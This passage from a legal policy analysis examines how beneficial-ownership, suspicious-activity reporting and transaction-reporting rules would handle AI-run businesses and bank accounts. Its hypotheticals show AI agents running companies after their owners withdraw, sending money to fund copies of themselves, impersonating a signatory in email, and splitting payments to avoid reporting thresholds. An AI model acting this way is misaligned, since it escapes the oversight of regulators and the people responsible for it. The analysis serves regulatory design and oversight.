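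Wyoming's DAO law still assumes that the company has members. As passed in 2021, it also dissolves a DAO that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. That would remove an abandoned DAO, but not one run by an AI that served 25 clients every month.

In 2024 Wyoming added a nonprofit form for DAOs with at least 100 members. It is a legal person separate from its members and needs no state filing to exist. FinCEN excludes unincorporated associations from the CDD rule's ownership check because they are not legally separate from the people in them. That reason does not apply to Wyoming's form, but the rule mainly covers entities created by a public filing, so a bank could plausibly conclude that it did not have to look for a beneficial owner. It would still have to identify the association itself. The 100-member minimum makes the form a poor choice for a single AI, unless the members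 were crypto wallets whose owners nobody had checked.

### Would the law recognise a company with no members?

State law might dissolve such a company. Under the uniform act on which many states have based their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Delaware's law also dissolves an LLC that has no members unless somebody takes the last member's place. Bayern argues that the 90-day provision is a default that the operating agreement can change. The uniform act can be read this way, but a court might well refuse to treat a rule about replacing a lost member as permission for a company meant to operate without one. This reading is weaker in Delaware, where saving the company involves admitting a new member.

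Two LLCs can also own each other, so that neither is ever without a member. A bank looking for an individual who owned 25% of either company would trace its ownership to the other company and back again without finding anyone. The ownership test allows for there being no such individual.

The founder may also be harder to remove than Bayern's plan suggests. Under the uniform act, a member who leaves normally keeps his right to the company's distributions but loses his say in running it. Unless he had given away that right, a bank might have to treat him as the owner, and the $144,000 annual surplus would not in practice belong to the AI.

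A court could also pierce the corporate veil, which means ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owners. Judges sometimes do this if the owners have used the company to evade their obligations. It would work well against a founder who let software cheat clients while he collected the profits. It would work less well if no human profited or gave instructions, because the court would find nobody behind the company. The court could still order the company to pay its debts from its own account.

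These objections cast doubt on whether a memberless company is a legal person, but they would not help a bank much. An LLC can legally dissolve without anyone telling its bank, and the state's public record may still list it as active as long as its annual reports and fees arrive. A memberless company is also unnecessary for most purposes, because an owner who stops paying attention leaves the AI in charge just as effectively while remaining a member on paper.

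### The senior-manager rule in other countries

FATF's standards also lead banks in other countries to identify a person. A bank first looks for the people who ultimately own a controlling share of the company. If it finds none, or doubts that they are really in control, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means. If that also fails, it identifies a senior managing official. The US rule, by contrast, requires a manager's name in every case.

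British regulations follow this order and set the ownership test at more than 25%. A bank that has exhausted all possible means of finding the beneficial owner may treat the senior person responsible for managing the company as the beneficial owner, but it must keep a record of its search. British company law also requires every company to have at least one human director, so it is hard for a company to have no such person.

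The EU's 2024 Regulation requires more candid records. A bank that finds no beneficial owner must record that and then identify the company's senior managers. Companies must likewise tell the national ownership register if they have no beneficial owner or cannot determine who it is, and explain why. A search of these records might turn up companies that an AI runs, but many entries would be ordinary businesses with scattered shareholders, and each would still name a manager.

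All of these rules assume that a person manages the company. That is reasonable for a family firm or a multinational, where the hard part is finding the owner behind the manager. In an AI-run company, the person named as manager may not actually manage it.

### Nominees and outdated names

The rules give whoever sets up an AI-run company a reason to name a human, so there will probably be a human name on file. FinCEN does not accept "nominees" or "straw men" as beneficial owners, and it expects the person named under the control test to be a high-level official responsible for running the company. But the bank may rely on what the company tells it, so the ban works only if something makes the bank doubt that information.

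FinCEN also expects the named official to have access to information about the company's daily operations, but does not expressly require him to use it. If the signatory in version B held the title of manager, had the legal power to fire the AI and could read the accounts whenever he liked, he might satisfy the control test without ever firing the AI or reading the accounts. The phrase "responsible for how the organization is run" arguably implies some real activity, and that reading better fits the rule's purpose, but a bank would struggle to distinguish an idle manager from a busy one by looking at a form.

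A bank's file can become misleading without anyone lying. Suppose the founder runs the company himself and names himself as its controller when he opens its account in March. In June he hands everything to the AI and withdraws. His certification was accurate when he signed it, and the bank does not have to ask again until it learns of the change or opens another account for the company without using the February relief. The file will therefore most likely show an outdated name if the company drifted into AI control, or a nominee if somebody planned it from the start.

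If a bank discovers that the person named as a company's controller no longer controls it, the bank does not necessarily have reason to suspect a crime. An outdated name, unlike a knowingly false one, need not involve any offence.

### A report, a refusal or neither?

In the US, a bank that cannot identify a company's beneficial owner does not automatically have to file a SAR or close the account. FFIEC's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, guidance from the council that sets common standards for federal bank examiners, leaves the response largely to the bank's own procedures. When the bank cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows who the owners are, those procedures should describe when to refuse an account, what the customer may do while checks continue, when to close an account, and when to file a SAR "in accordance with applicable law and regulation".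 That phrase refers to the ordinary SAR rule, so an unanswered question about ownership is reportable only if a transaction also meets one of the rule's conditions.

An empty ownership section is often normal. If five friends each own 20% of a company, nobody reaches the 25% threshold, and the bank records only the manager. FFIEC warns that a bank may have to file a SAR if it suspects that owners arranged their shares to stay below the threshold. An AI-run company with no owners has not necessarily arranged anything to avoid the rule.

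The control section cannot be left empty because the rule requires a name. If an applicant told a US bank that an AI ran the company and no human was responsible for it, the bank could not complete the check and would almost certainly refuse the account. The bank might have nothing to report, because opening an account is not a transaction and no money would have moved. If the same company named a nominee, it would probably get the account, and the bank would have no reason to report that either. The present rules thus penalise the honest application, and FinCEN might not receive a report about either one.

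The bank must identify the controller again if it later learns facts that call the earlier information into question. Suppose an analyst phones the maintenance company's manager about the growing balance, and he says he left a year ago. If the company can name a new controller, the account can stay open. If it can't, the bank will probably close the account. The bank would also file a SAR if the manager's departure made the payments suspicious, which it may not, since the company has 25 real clients.

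FATF's standards, the British rules and the EU Regulation all require a bank that cannot complete its checks to turn the customer away and consider filing a report. This requirement does not apply to a bank that can complete the checks by naming a senior manager.

### Legal personhood as a form of registration

Some scholars would deal with the missing human by giving the AI its own legal status. Brensing proposes a pair of companies. The AI would run an operating company, limited to stated purposes, that would own assets, sign contracts and answer for its debts. A human-controlled holding company would own the operating company, could veto its decisions or shut it down, and would keep formal liability. Brensing treats legal personhood as a practical tool that requires no view on whether an AI is conscious, just as the law lets a corporation own property without supposing that it has feelings.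 A pilot with EU limited companies is under development and has no results yet.

This would be an improvement for a bank. It could accurately record that an AI runs the operating company and that a particular person can stop it, and it would know whom to call with questions. Brensing cites Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who argue that an AI with legal personhood would need assets in its own name that a court could seize. Money in a registered company's account meets that need much better than money in an absent freelancer's account.

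The usual objection is that personhood would become a liability shield. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that companies would push blame onto artificial persons with nothing to lose. Brensing replies that the holding company remains liable and that courts can pierce the veil if someone abuses the structure. But if the holding company owned only shares in the operating company, an injured client could recover only what the AI had saved, unless a court was willing to pursue the human owner.

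Brensing justifies the proposal by cases in which no human was ever meaningfully in control. A rival proposal by Noam Kolt would require a responsible human to remain identifiable at every stage, and Brensing criticises it for failing in those cases. Yet Brensing's two-company structure also needs a human with a veto. If that person loses interest or dies, the bank again has an outdated name on file. An AI that escaped its developer, or a person who wanted to set one loose, would also have little reason to register, because an ordinary LLC and a nominee would be enough.

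Personhood is therefore most useful for registering AI businesses whose owners are willing to be found. A bank would learn nothing from it about the others unless the law also made registration a condition of having an account. Legal personhood also creates contracts and property claims that are expensive to undo, as Brensing concedes. If a government later decided that an AI should not accumulate money, it would have to take the money from a company with a legal right to keep it.

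## Is a bank protected if it reports AI control without suspecting a crime?

A US bank probably has no special protection from a customer's lawsuit if it tells FinCEN only that it thinks software runs the account. A federal safe harbor shields banks from lawsuits over their reports, but it covers a voluntary report only if the report concerns a possible violation of the law. Courts disagree about whether the bank must believe the violation it reports is real, but that disagreement matters little when the report mentions no violation.

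### Which reports the safe harbor covers

The safe harbor is section 5318(g)(3) of Title 31. The text in govinfo's *Title 31—Money and Finance § 5318* protects a financial institution and its staff when they make one of three kinds of disclosure:

- a voluntary disclosure to a government agency of "any possible violation of law or regulation"
- a disclosure "pursuant to this subsection", such as a report that the SAR rules require
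- a disclosure under "any other authority"

A customer cannot sue the bank for making a covered disclosure, whether under federal or state law or for breach of contract. The customer also cannot sue the bank for failing to tell them about the disclosure. The protection applies only to private claims, so the government can still fine or prosecute the bank.

Judge Carnes (1997), in *Lopez v. First Union National Bank of Florida*, explained the three categories for the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Patricia Lopez alleged that her bank let federal agents see two wire transfers on spoken instructions alone. The government later kept $108,359 of her money, and she sued the bank. The court had to assume that her allegations were true, and it allowed the case to continue. It held that "other authority" must be a source of law, such as a statute, regulation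 or court order, so an official's request does not qualify.

If an official worried about AI phoned a bank and asked which accounts are run by software, the bank could not rely on the call for protection. The FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, drew the same lesson in *FIL 36 98*. The letter explains that First Union had relied on the request instead of deciding for itself that something was suspicious. No statute or regulation yet authorises banks to report AI control as such, so the third category does not protect them.

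### Must the bank believe in the violation?

In *Lopez*, the court read a good-faith requirement into the first category. A bank has immunity if it honestly suspects that someone may have broken a law, even if nobody did.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, disagreed two years later in *Lee v. Bankers Trust Company* (1999). Let Lee, a former managing director at Bankers Trust, sued for defamation over a SAR he believed the bank had filed about him. Judge McLaughlin rejected the claim. The Southern District of Texas later quoted his description of the safe harbor as "an unqualified privilege" in *Whitney Nat. Bank v. Karam* (2004).

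The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts and Puerto Rico, agreed with *Lee* in 2003. In *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico*, a businessman deposited a $300,000 cheque that he knew his other account could not cover. He expected profits from an investment that turned out to be a scam. The bank reported him for possible cheque fraud, and the FBI arrested him. After prosecutors dropped the charges, he sued, arguing that the bank had known he was innocent.

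The court did not require good faith, mainly because the statute does not mention it and Congress had removed a good-faith condition from an earlier version of the bill. The court found the policy arguments more evenly balanced. An honest bank might have to go through a trial to prove what its staff believed if good faith were required, but the victim of a malicious report may have no remedy if it is not. The court's reading fits the text better than the one in *Lopez*, although it leaves more wrongs without compensation.

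In 2019 the First Circuit went further. William and Peter Deutsch sued the broker Fidelity over a SAR that had accused them of manipulating a company's share price. FindLaw reports that the court granted immunity even if the alleged violation was "objectively impossible". According to Justia's *AER Advisors Inc. v. Fidelity Brokerage Services, LLC* (2019), the Deutsches wanted the Eleventh Circuit's rule applied because their case began in a court there, but the judges used their own circuit's law. The Deutsches then asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and Fidelity's lawyers opposed the request in *Brief in Opposition* (Pace, Dvoretzky and Bentz). The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement between the circuits.

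FinCEN's *Federal Court Reaffirms Protections Financial Institutions* explains that most courts side with *Lee*. The law firm Riker Danzig describes another case in which the court refused to make an exception for bad faith and applied the safe harbor even though the bank had not filed a formal SAR.

### A report that mentions only AI control

Suppose the bank in version B writes to FinCEN that it thinks software runs the account, without mentioning a possible offence. In Florida, the safe harbor would probably not cover this as a voluntary report, because the bank has no good-faith suspicion that anyone broke a law and may even be sure that nobody did.

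The bank would probably also lose in New York or Massachusetts. Courts there do not consider what the bank believed, but they still require the report to disclose a possible violation, and a statement about who chooses an account's payments does not disclose one. By contrast, the court in *Stoutt* found that the bank had identified a possible violation "by any objective test", and the report on the Deutsches named an offence, however weak the accusation was.

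The bank could argue that an unsupervised business may well be breaking some rule by accident, but then almost any fact about a customer would qualify, and the word "violation" would no longer limit what the safe harbor covers. A better argument comes from a Federal Reserve regulation, quoted by Riker Danzig, that describes the safe harbor as covering reports of "suspicious activities" as well as crimes. But a regulation cannot extend the statute, and the bank would still have to explain what it found suspicious.

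The second category offers more protection because it covers any report that the SAR rule requires. If the rule on unexplained transactions is read broadly, it requires more reports, and banks are protected when they make them. But the report must be about payments the bank cannot explain, not just about the AI.

A bank would risk prosecution if it added an offence it does not suspect, such as tax evasion, to bring its report within the safe harbor. A knowingly false statement to the government is a crime, and the safe harbor gives no immunity from prosecution. The addition might defeat a private lawsuit in New York or Massachusetts, but it would also mislead FinCEN about why the bank had filed.

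The second lawsuit in *Lopez* suggests that a bank may not be protected if it reports AI-controlled accounts in bulk. BankAtlantic told federal agents about "unusual amounts" and "unusual movements" of money, then allegedly gave them details of about 1,100 accounts. The agents seized the accounts and later released between 400 and 600 of them because they had no connection with money laundering. The court held that a bank needs a good-faith basis for connecting each account it discloses with the suspected illegality. A bank would have the same problem if its software flagged 1,100 accounts as probably run by AI and it sent FinCEN the whole list, unless it could link each account to a suspected offence.

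### What the customer could sue for

The most direct claim against the bank is under the Right to Financial Privacy Act, a 1978 statute that restricts what banks may tell the federal government about their customers. The Act has its own exception for volunteered information, but it too requires a possible violation of law. As Carnes explained, the exception lets the bank disclose only the account holder's name and the nature of the suspected illegal activity. In a later case, the Eleventh Circuit left open whether the bank must actually suspect a crime or only have reasonable grounds to suspect one. A report that merely described an AI's transactions would meet neither standard.

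The Act protects individuals and partnerships of up to five people. The signatory in version B could rely on it because he opened the account in his own name, but a company could not. He could recover $100 and any actual loss, plus punitive damages if the bank broke the Act wilfully.

A contract claim would depend on what the bank had promised about confidentiality. Banks write account agreements mainly to protect themselves. In a case before the Eleventh Circuit (2025), the agreement let Truist freeze an account if it believed in good faith that the customer's actions might cause the bank a loss. Such a clause could help a bank defend a freeze, but it does not authorise the bank to give the customer's records to the government.

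Defamation would be harder to prove. The statement that software runs the account may be true, and it does not obviously damage anyone's reputation. The signatory would have a better case if the report implied that he had lent his account to criminals. A bank that reports a suspected crime can also rely on a common-law privilege, although courts often require good faith and reasonable grounds. That privilege might not apply either if the bank reported no crime.

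The practical risk is smaller than this list suggests, because SARs are secret. The signatory would usually not know a report existed, and courts generally refuse to let plaintiffs see one. Lopez and Stoutt went to court after the government had seized money or made an arrest. Either is unlikely to follow from a report that alleges no crime.

### Sharing suspicions with other banks

One bank might see only a small part of an AI's business, but Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered financial institutions share information with each other about possible money laundering or terrorism. This sharing is voluntary and has its own safe harbor.

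On 12 June 2026 FinCEN issued new guidance on the provision. Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026) explains that banks may share suspicions of fraud in real time, orally or in writing, without first identifying the proceeds. According to Sidley's *Beyond AML*, FinCEN reasons that fraud offences are on the list of crimes whose proceeds the main laundering statute covers. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) adds that banks can share information about attempted as well as completed transactions.

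Some of the information FinCEN lists as shareable, such as IP addresses, similar identifying details on different accounts, and logins from places far apart, could help banks recognise one AI behind several accounts. But AI control is not one of the listed crimes. Two banks would have no clear protection if they shared information only because they had noticed the same software running accounts at both. They would have that protection if they suspected that somebody had bought the signatories' logins to move stolen money.

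Even when banks share information about fraud, their protection is less certain than the guidance suggests. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* notes that no court has tested FinCEN's reading and that some experts want Congress to settle the matter. A bank would have a much weaker case if it relied on the same provision to share information about honest AI businesses.

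### What the bank may tell the signatory

A bank may not reveal a SAR, or any information that would show that one exists, to the person it concerns. Some banks had taken this to mean they could hardly speak to customers about suspicious payments. FinCEN and the federal banking agencies corrected that impression on 2 September 2026 in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*.

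The bank can discuss the dates, amounts and parties of transactions, even if a sensible customer would guess that it has filed a report. It can ask where money came from and what a payment was for. It can also tell the customer that it is closing his account because of suspicious activity, or warn him about "money mules", people who move criminal money for others, sometimes without realising it. The bank in version B can therefore ask the signatory whether he makes the decisions and request copies of the 25 clients' contracts.

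If the AI that controls an account also reads the signatory's email and answers in his name, the bank may be writing to the AI without knowing it. A careless message could then reveal a SAR to the AI. A phone call would be safer, or a meeting at a branch if the bank suspects that software could imitate the signatory's voice.

### Protected disclosures in the UK

British law also ties protection to suspected crime. Under section 337 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a report does not breach any duty of confidentiality if the person making it meets the test of knowledge or suspicion that triggers the duty to report, and reports as soon as practicable. A report that mentioned only AI control would not meet these conditions, so the bank would still owe its customer the ordinary duty of confidentiality.

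Section 338 separately covers reports in which a bank asks for consent to handle money it suspects is criminal. Since 2015 it has expressly ruled out civil liability for such a report if the bank makes it in good faith. That good-faith condition makes the provision closer to *Lopez* than to *Lee*.

A British bank that delays a payment because it suspects money laundering may have to prove in court that its staff really suspected it. HSBC delayed several of Jayesh Shah's payments in 2006 and 2007 while it waited for official consent, and he claimed that the delays had cost him more than $300 million. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Shah v HSBC* that the main claim had to go to trial, because the bank had to prove its staff's suspicion. HSBC did so in 2012 and won. The judge also held that its contract with Shah contained an implied term that let it refuse a payment while it suspected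 money laundering and had no consent. A bank could not rely on that term if it delayed an AI's $28,000 cloud payment only because software had ordered it.

### The risk of closing the account

A bank that is uneasy about an AI-controlled account might prefer to close it. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking". According to Gibson Dunn, the order covers restricting access to financial services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs or "lawful business activity". It directed regulators to identify banks that had done this and take remedial action, including fines.

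Federal prosecutors in Washington had subpoenaed several of the largest US banks by June 2026, according to reports summarised by Gibson Dunn. The prosecutors asked whether the banks had closed accounts for political reasons, who the customers were and why the banks had acted. Their stated concern was politics, which does not obviously cover an AI selling software maintenance. But that business is lawful, and a bank that closed the account simply because it disliked AI would find its decision hard to explain.

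Whatever the business does, a bank has a better reason to close the account if it cannot establish who controls the account or if the signatory lied. The bank should record these reasons when it closes the account, because the safe harbor protects disclosures but does not cover the closure or block government action.

The executive order targets restrictions on service, and a confidential report restricts nothing, so the order gives a bank some reason to file a report and keep the account open. The safe harbor gives the bank a reason not to file if it suspects no violation. A bank that is satisfied the business is honest may therefore be safest if it neither files a report nor restricts the account.

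### What a careful bank would do in version B

The bank would first phone the signatory about the payments. If his explanation and the clients' contracts accounted for the payments, the bank could close the alert. It would not send FinCEN a report just to mention the AI, because the safe harbor probably would not cover such a report.

If he could not explain the payments, the bank would file a SAR describing them and its suspicion that he had lent his account to someone else. It could include evidence that software makes the decisions, such as login records. AI control would then be part of the evidence for a suspicion the bank actually holds, so the report would have a good claim to protection in every circuit. *Stoutt* also suggests that the bank could safely answer investigators' follow-up questions.

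When a bank is in doubt, it should lean towards filing a report. In March 2026 FinCEN fined the broker Canaccord Genuity $80 million for wilful violations of the BSA, including failing to promptly detect and report suspicious activity by high-risk customers. Those failures were far worse than one missed report, but a lawsuit from a signatory who has forgotten his account is still a much smaller danger than a fine for not reporting.

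## Could reports triggered by size, place or transaction type fill the gap?

Reports that don't require suspicion could fill only part of the gap. Some existing reports would record an AI's larger payments, but under the name of an ordinary customer, because filers don't have to state whether a person decided to make the payment. FinCEN could design a report that requires this information, but the answers would come mostly from honest customers, and courts disagree about whether the Treasury may require reports on a whole class of lawful transactions.

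### Cash reports

A bank files a threshold report because of an observable fact, such as the amount of cash in a transaction. Section 5313 of Title 31 lets the Treasury require reports of cash transactions, and Treasury regulations set the threshold at more than $10,000, counting all of a customer's cash on the same business day. Other businesses, such as car dealers, use Form 8300 to report cash payments above the same amount. In its review of fiscal year 2023, FinCEN counted about 20.8 million cash reports from financial firms and more than 400,000 Forms 8300, compared with 4.6 million SARs.

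An AI whose clients pay electronically triggers neither report, however much it earns. The Treasury could not change this by lowering the threshold, because section 5313 covers only cash and certain substitutes, which do not include ordinary bank transfers.

Form 8300 may eventually be more useful. Congress extended it to crypto assets in 2021, but in January 2024 the Internal Revenue Service told businesses not to count them until it issued regulations. With those regulations in place, a cloud company that received $28,000 in stablecoins from the maintenance AI would have to report the payment and identify the payer, even if the coins came from a self-hosted wallet.

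### Records and reports of electronic transfers

US banks must keep details of most wire transfers of $3,000 or more for five years. The rule excludes card payments and transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries most American wages and bills. If the maintenance business wired its $28,000 cloud bill, the bank would keep the signatory's name and address, the amount, the date and the name of the cloud company's bank. The clients' payments of $1,600 are below the threshold, however they are made.

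Banks do not send these records to FinCEN, so an investigator has to know which bank to ask. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad. The plan would also have covered crypto, but FinCEN withdrew it on 6 November 2026 (Keely, 2026, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

Australia and Canada go further and collect reports on international transfers. An Australian bank must tell AUSTRAC about every instruction to send money into or out of the country, whatever the amount. Canadian banks send FINTRAC reports of international electronic transfers of C$10,000 or more, and Canadian firms also report receiving that much in crypto. According to the two agencies' annual reports, AUSTRAC receives well over 100 million transfer reports a year and FINTRAC more than 20 million.

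If version B's account were in Sydney, ten of the 25 clients were abroad and the cloud company were American, AUSTRAC would receive 11 reports a month, or 132 a year. If the account were in Toronto instead, the bank would report the cloud bill 12 times a year, and the clients' payments only if enough of them arrived within 24 hours to reach the threshold together. An analyst who already knew about the AI could use these reports to reconstruct much of its business, but the reports alone would suggest a freelancer with foreign clients and a large computing bill.

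The US could collect similar reports without a new statute. In 2004 Congress let the Treasury require reports of cross-border electronic transfers if it finds the reports reasonably necessary to fight money laundering and terrorist financing. FinCEN proposed a rule in 2010 but never completed it. Even a completed rule would not cover an AI with American clients and an American cloud provider, because its payments would be domestic.

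### Geographic targeting orders

A geographic targeting order (GTO) can reach domestic electronic payments. Section 5326 of Title 31 lets the Treasury order firms in a particular area to report transactions if it has reasonable grounds to think the reports are necessary for the BSA's purposes. An order lasts up to 180 days, but the Treasury can renew it. FinCEN has been issuing GTOs on house purchases since 2016.

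On 9 January 2026 the Treasury announced a GTO for Hennepin and Ramsey counties in Minnesota, which include Minneapolis and St Paul, as part of a campaign against benefits fraud. According to National Law Review's *FinCen Renews its Focus on Minnesota* (2026), banks and money transmitters there must report transfers of $3,000 or more to recipients outside the US. The first order ran from 12 February to 10 August, and FinCEN renewed it until 6 February 2027. El Cronista's *U.S. authorities will monitor transfers over $3,000 from people in these areas* (2026) adds that the order applies only if the sender gives an address in the area, and that it does not block payments.

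The bank reports the sender's account number and the recipient's name, address, date of birth, phone number, email address and account number. It must also report whether the money includes payments from a government contract or benefit programme. It has to collect these details even if the payment instruction does not contain them. At first, FinCEN let banks report only what they already kept under the record-keeping rule, but it did not extend that relief in August.

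If version B's signatory lived in Minneapolis and his cloud company billed him from Ireland, FinCEN would receive a report on each $28,000 payment. It would learn who received the money and that none of it came from public funds. If the cloud company were in Seattle, FinCEN would receive no report. Still, the question about public funds shows that a GTO can make a bank ask its customer for information that the payment itself does not reveal, so a future order could make banks ask whether software had decided on the payment.

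The southwest border GTO applies to cash, so it would miss the maintenance business. The original March 2025 order required money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California to report cash transactions of more than $200. The latest version covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in parts of Texas and New Mexico, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). It runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027.

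The litigation over the border order matters more for AI than the order's contents. A small money services business in San Diego challenged the order, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) stopped FinCEN from enforcing it in that district. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Injunction Against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) reports that a divided appeals court upheld the injunction on 13 July 2026. Section 5326 allows FinCEN to act by order, which in administrative law normally means a decision about identified parties. The court thought FinCEN had probably issued a general rule instead, because it covered every money services business in an area with more than a million residents. A general rule would have required FinCEN to publish a proposal and invite comments first.

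The ruling is preliminary, but a GTO requiring every bank in California to report AI-controlled accounts would have the same weakness. FinCEN could more easily defend an order addressed to ten named banks and crypto exchanges, which might be enough for a first count of such accounts.

It is hard to tell what these orders have achieved, because there appear to be no public figures for investigations or convictions that began with a Minnesota or border report. The best-known result is FinCEN's finding that about 42% of the house purchases reported under GTOs from 2017 to early 2024 involved people or companies who were also the subject of a SAR.

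### Special measures against foreign targets

Section 5318A of Title 31 lets the Treasury require extra records and reports, or restrict accounts, after it finds that a foreign country, foreign bank or class of cross-border transactions is a "primary money laundering concern". According to Oaks and Lenahan-Pfahlert, FinCEN used this power in October 2025 to bar US institutions from keeping correspondent accounts for the Cambodian financial group Huione. Banks use these accounts to make payments for one another.

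Honest software maintenance is not a laundering concern, and a business with only American clients and suppliers has no foreign element. The Treasury could use special measures against a foreign exchange that became popular with AI agents and also laundered stolen money, but honest agents with accounts there would lose access along with the thieves.

### The real estate rule

A FinCEN rule on house sales, adopted in August 2024, is the closest test of whether the Treasury may require reports on a whole class of lawful transactions. It covered transfers of homes to companies or trusts without a loan from a regulated lender, at any price and anywhere in the US. FinCEN was concerned that no lender checks the buyer in these deals. The rule exempted some transfers, including those caused by death, divorce or bankruptcy.

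One of the professionals involved in the sale had to file. The rule ranked seven roles, starting with the settlement agent and ending with whoever prepared the deed. The report identified the seller, the company or trust that bought the home, the buyer's beneficial owners and anyone who signed on the buyer's behalf. Unlike a SAR, the report was not confidential. FinCEN expected 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year and a first-year cost of $428.4 million to $690.4 million.

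In *Fidelity National Financial v. Bessent*, a title insurer argued that FinCEN could require reports only on individual suspicious transactions. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected that argument in its *Order* on 19 February 2026. The court thought the BSA's provision on simpler filing for routine reports would make little sense if somebody had to assess each transaction separately.

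The court also relied on section 5318(a)(2), which lets the Treasury, to ensure compliance with the BSA or guard against illicit finance, require firms to maintain "appropriate procedures, including the collection and reporting of certain information". The court treated reporting as one of these procedures, so this provision alone authorised the rule. It also held that the limits on GTOs do not restrict rules made under section 5318, and it found no breach of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

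Six days later, Judge Hendrix (2026) in northern Texas upheld the rule as a valid use of Congress's power over interstate commerce. Then, on 19 March, another Texas judge struck it down nationwide in *Flowers Title Companies v. Bessent*. The rule had taken effect in December 2025, but FinCEN had required reports only since 1 March.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) defines a suspicious transaction as one that tends to make people believe something is wrong, even on slight evidence. The court accepted that FinCEN need not assess every sale and could catch some legitimate ones. But it found that FinCEN had not shown the whole class of sales to be suspicious, since people avoid mortgages to save interest and investors use companies to limit their legal risk.

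The 42% figure did not persuade the court either, because it came from purchases above certain prices in areas FinCEN had selected, and banks might have filed many of the SARs out of caution. The court also read section 5318(a)(2) as letting FinCEN decide how firms report but not create new reports. Under FinCEN's reading, the agency could ignore the word "suspicious" in the main reporting provision whenever it liked.

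FinCEN appealed to the Fifth Circuit on 11 May, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule* (2026). MLex's *US judge 'misapplied' statutory interpretation in real estate rule, FinCEN says* (2026) reports that FinCEN told the court in August that the judge had "misapplied" his own interpretation of the statute. The insurer in *Fidelity* has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the American Land Title Association (2026) filed a supporting brief on 7 August. Neither court is known to have ruled. Nobody has to file reports in the meantime, and the North Carolina Bar Association's *Return to the Vault* (2026) notes that FinCEN will not demand reports on sales from this period even if it wins.

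A rule on AI-controlled accounts would be harder to defend in either court than the real estate rule. FinCEN could cite prosecutions and the 42% figure for house purchases, but it has no comparable evidence for lawful AI earnings. The Florida court upheld the real estate rule after finding these purchases suspicious enough, so its decision does not establish that FinCEN can require reports on any transaction that interests the government.

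FinCEN's best argument would be that the report helps with compliance, because banks have to record who controls a company and a report on AI control could reveal that the person on file no longer controls it. That argument fits the Florida court's reading of section 5318(a)(2) but fails on the Texas court's. If the Fifth Circuit upholds *Flowers*, FinCEN would probably need a new statute to require a permanent nationwide report, though it could still issue GTOs.

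### A sketch of an AI-agent report

The proposal in the table combines features of the existing reports. It covers outgoing payments because the main concern is what an AI can buy.

| Part of the report | Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | The bank, money transmitter or crypto exchange that holds the account | It sees the payments and already files reports |
| Which accounts | Those where the customer says that software decides on payments without a person's approval, or where the firm knows this from the login it issued | Staff do not have to guess from behaviour |
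| Amount | More than $10,000 leaving the account in a calendar month | It matches the familiar cash threshold and excludes small experiments |
| Timing | A first report when the account passes that amount, then one a year while it continues to do so | Monthly reports would mostly repeat each other |
| People | The legal owner, the human who can stop the AI, and the date on which the firm last spoke to that human | Outdated names would be easier to spot |
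| Money | Total income and spending, the largest payees, and any linked accounts or wallets the customer has declared | An analyst could see growth, computing purchases and payments to copies |
| Software | The AI's provider, if the customer knows it | FinCEN could connect accounts that use the same system |

In version A, the owner would tick a box saying software makes the payments. The $28,000 cloud bill would exceed the threshold in the first month, and the bank would file a report naming her. If the AI later sent $6,000 to fund a copy of itself, the next annual report would include the new wallet, provided she declared it. The bank would have to report the copy separately only if the copy also had an account with a regulated firm and spent more than $10,000 in a month.

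Cash reports are easy to file because a clerk can count the money, but a clerk can't see whether a person approved a payment. Coinbase knows when it has issued credentials to an agent, but a bank may see only an ordinary login if a customer has given software their own password. FinCEN could instead base reports on something banks can see, such as an account spending more than half its income on cloud computing. That test would cover the maintenance business, which spends 70%, but it might also cover many start-ups run by people.

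The filer also needs a way to get the answers. In National Mortgage News' *ALTA files brief in support of Fidelity in Fincen case*, the title industry complains that its members lack the power to obtain some of the information the real estate rule required. A bank has more leverage because it can refuse to open an account, but it cannot verify which AI system a customer uses, so the provider's name is optional in the table.

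### What the report would miss

The report would miss most of the accounts that cause concern. In version B, the signatory might never answer the bank's question, or the AI might answer it for him. In version C, whoever supplied a false name would probably also lie about who controls the account. If an AI used a self-hosted wallet, there would be no firm to file the report, although a seller that accepted its crypto might have to file Form 8300 if the IRS writes the missing regulations.

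An AI could also divide its cloud payments among three banks. Each would see about $9,333 a month, so none would have to file the report. But once FinCEN required the report, an AI or its owner who split payments to avoid it could meet the evasion test for SARs. If the three banks shared information and noticed the pattern, they might have to report lawful income that the SAR rule would not otherwise cover.

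A false answer to the question about control would also give a bank a reason to investigate. At present, a signatory can let software run his account without lying to the bank. The report might therefore be more useful for exposing false answers than for the information people submit on the forms.

### What it would cost honest users

Nearly every report would concern someone like the owner in version A. At the midpoints of FinCEN's estimates, the real estate rule would have cost about $680 per report in its first year. An AI-agent report would probably cost less, because the bank already holds most of the required information. At $680 each, 100,000 reports a year would cost $68 million, and banks would pass some of that on to customers.

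One report a year at that price would cost the maintenance business less than 0.5% of its $144,000 surplus. Monthly reports would cost $8,160, or nearly 6%. For an agent that spent $10,500 a month and cleared only $500, a single annual report would cost more than a month's profit.

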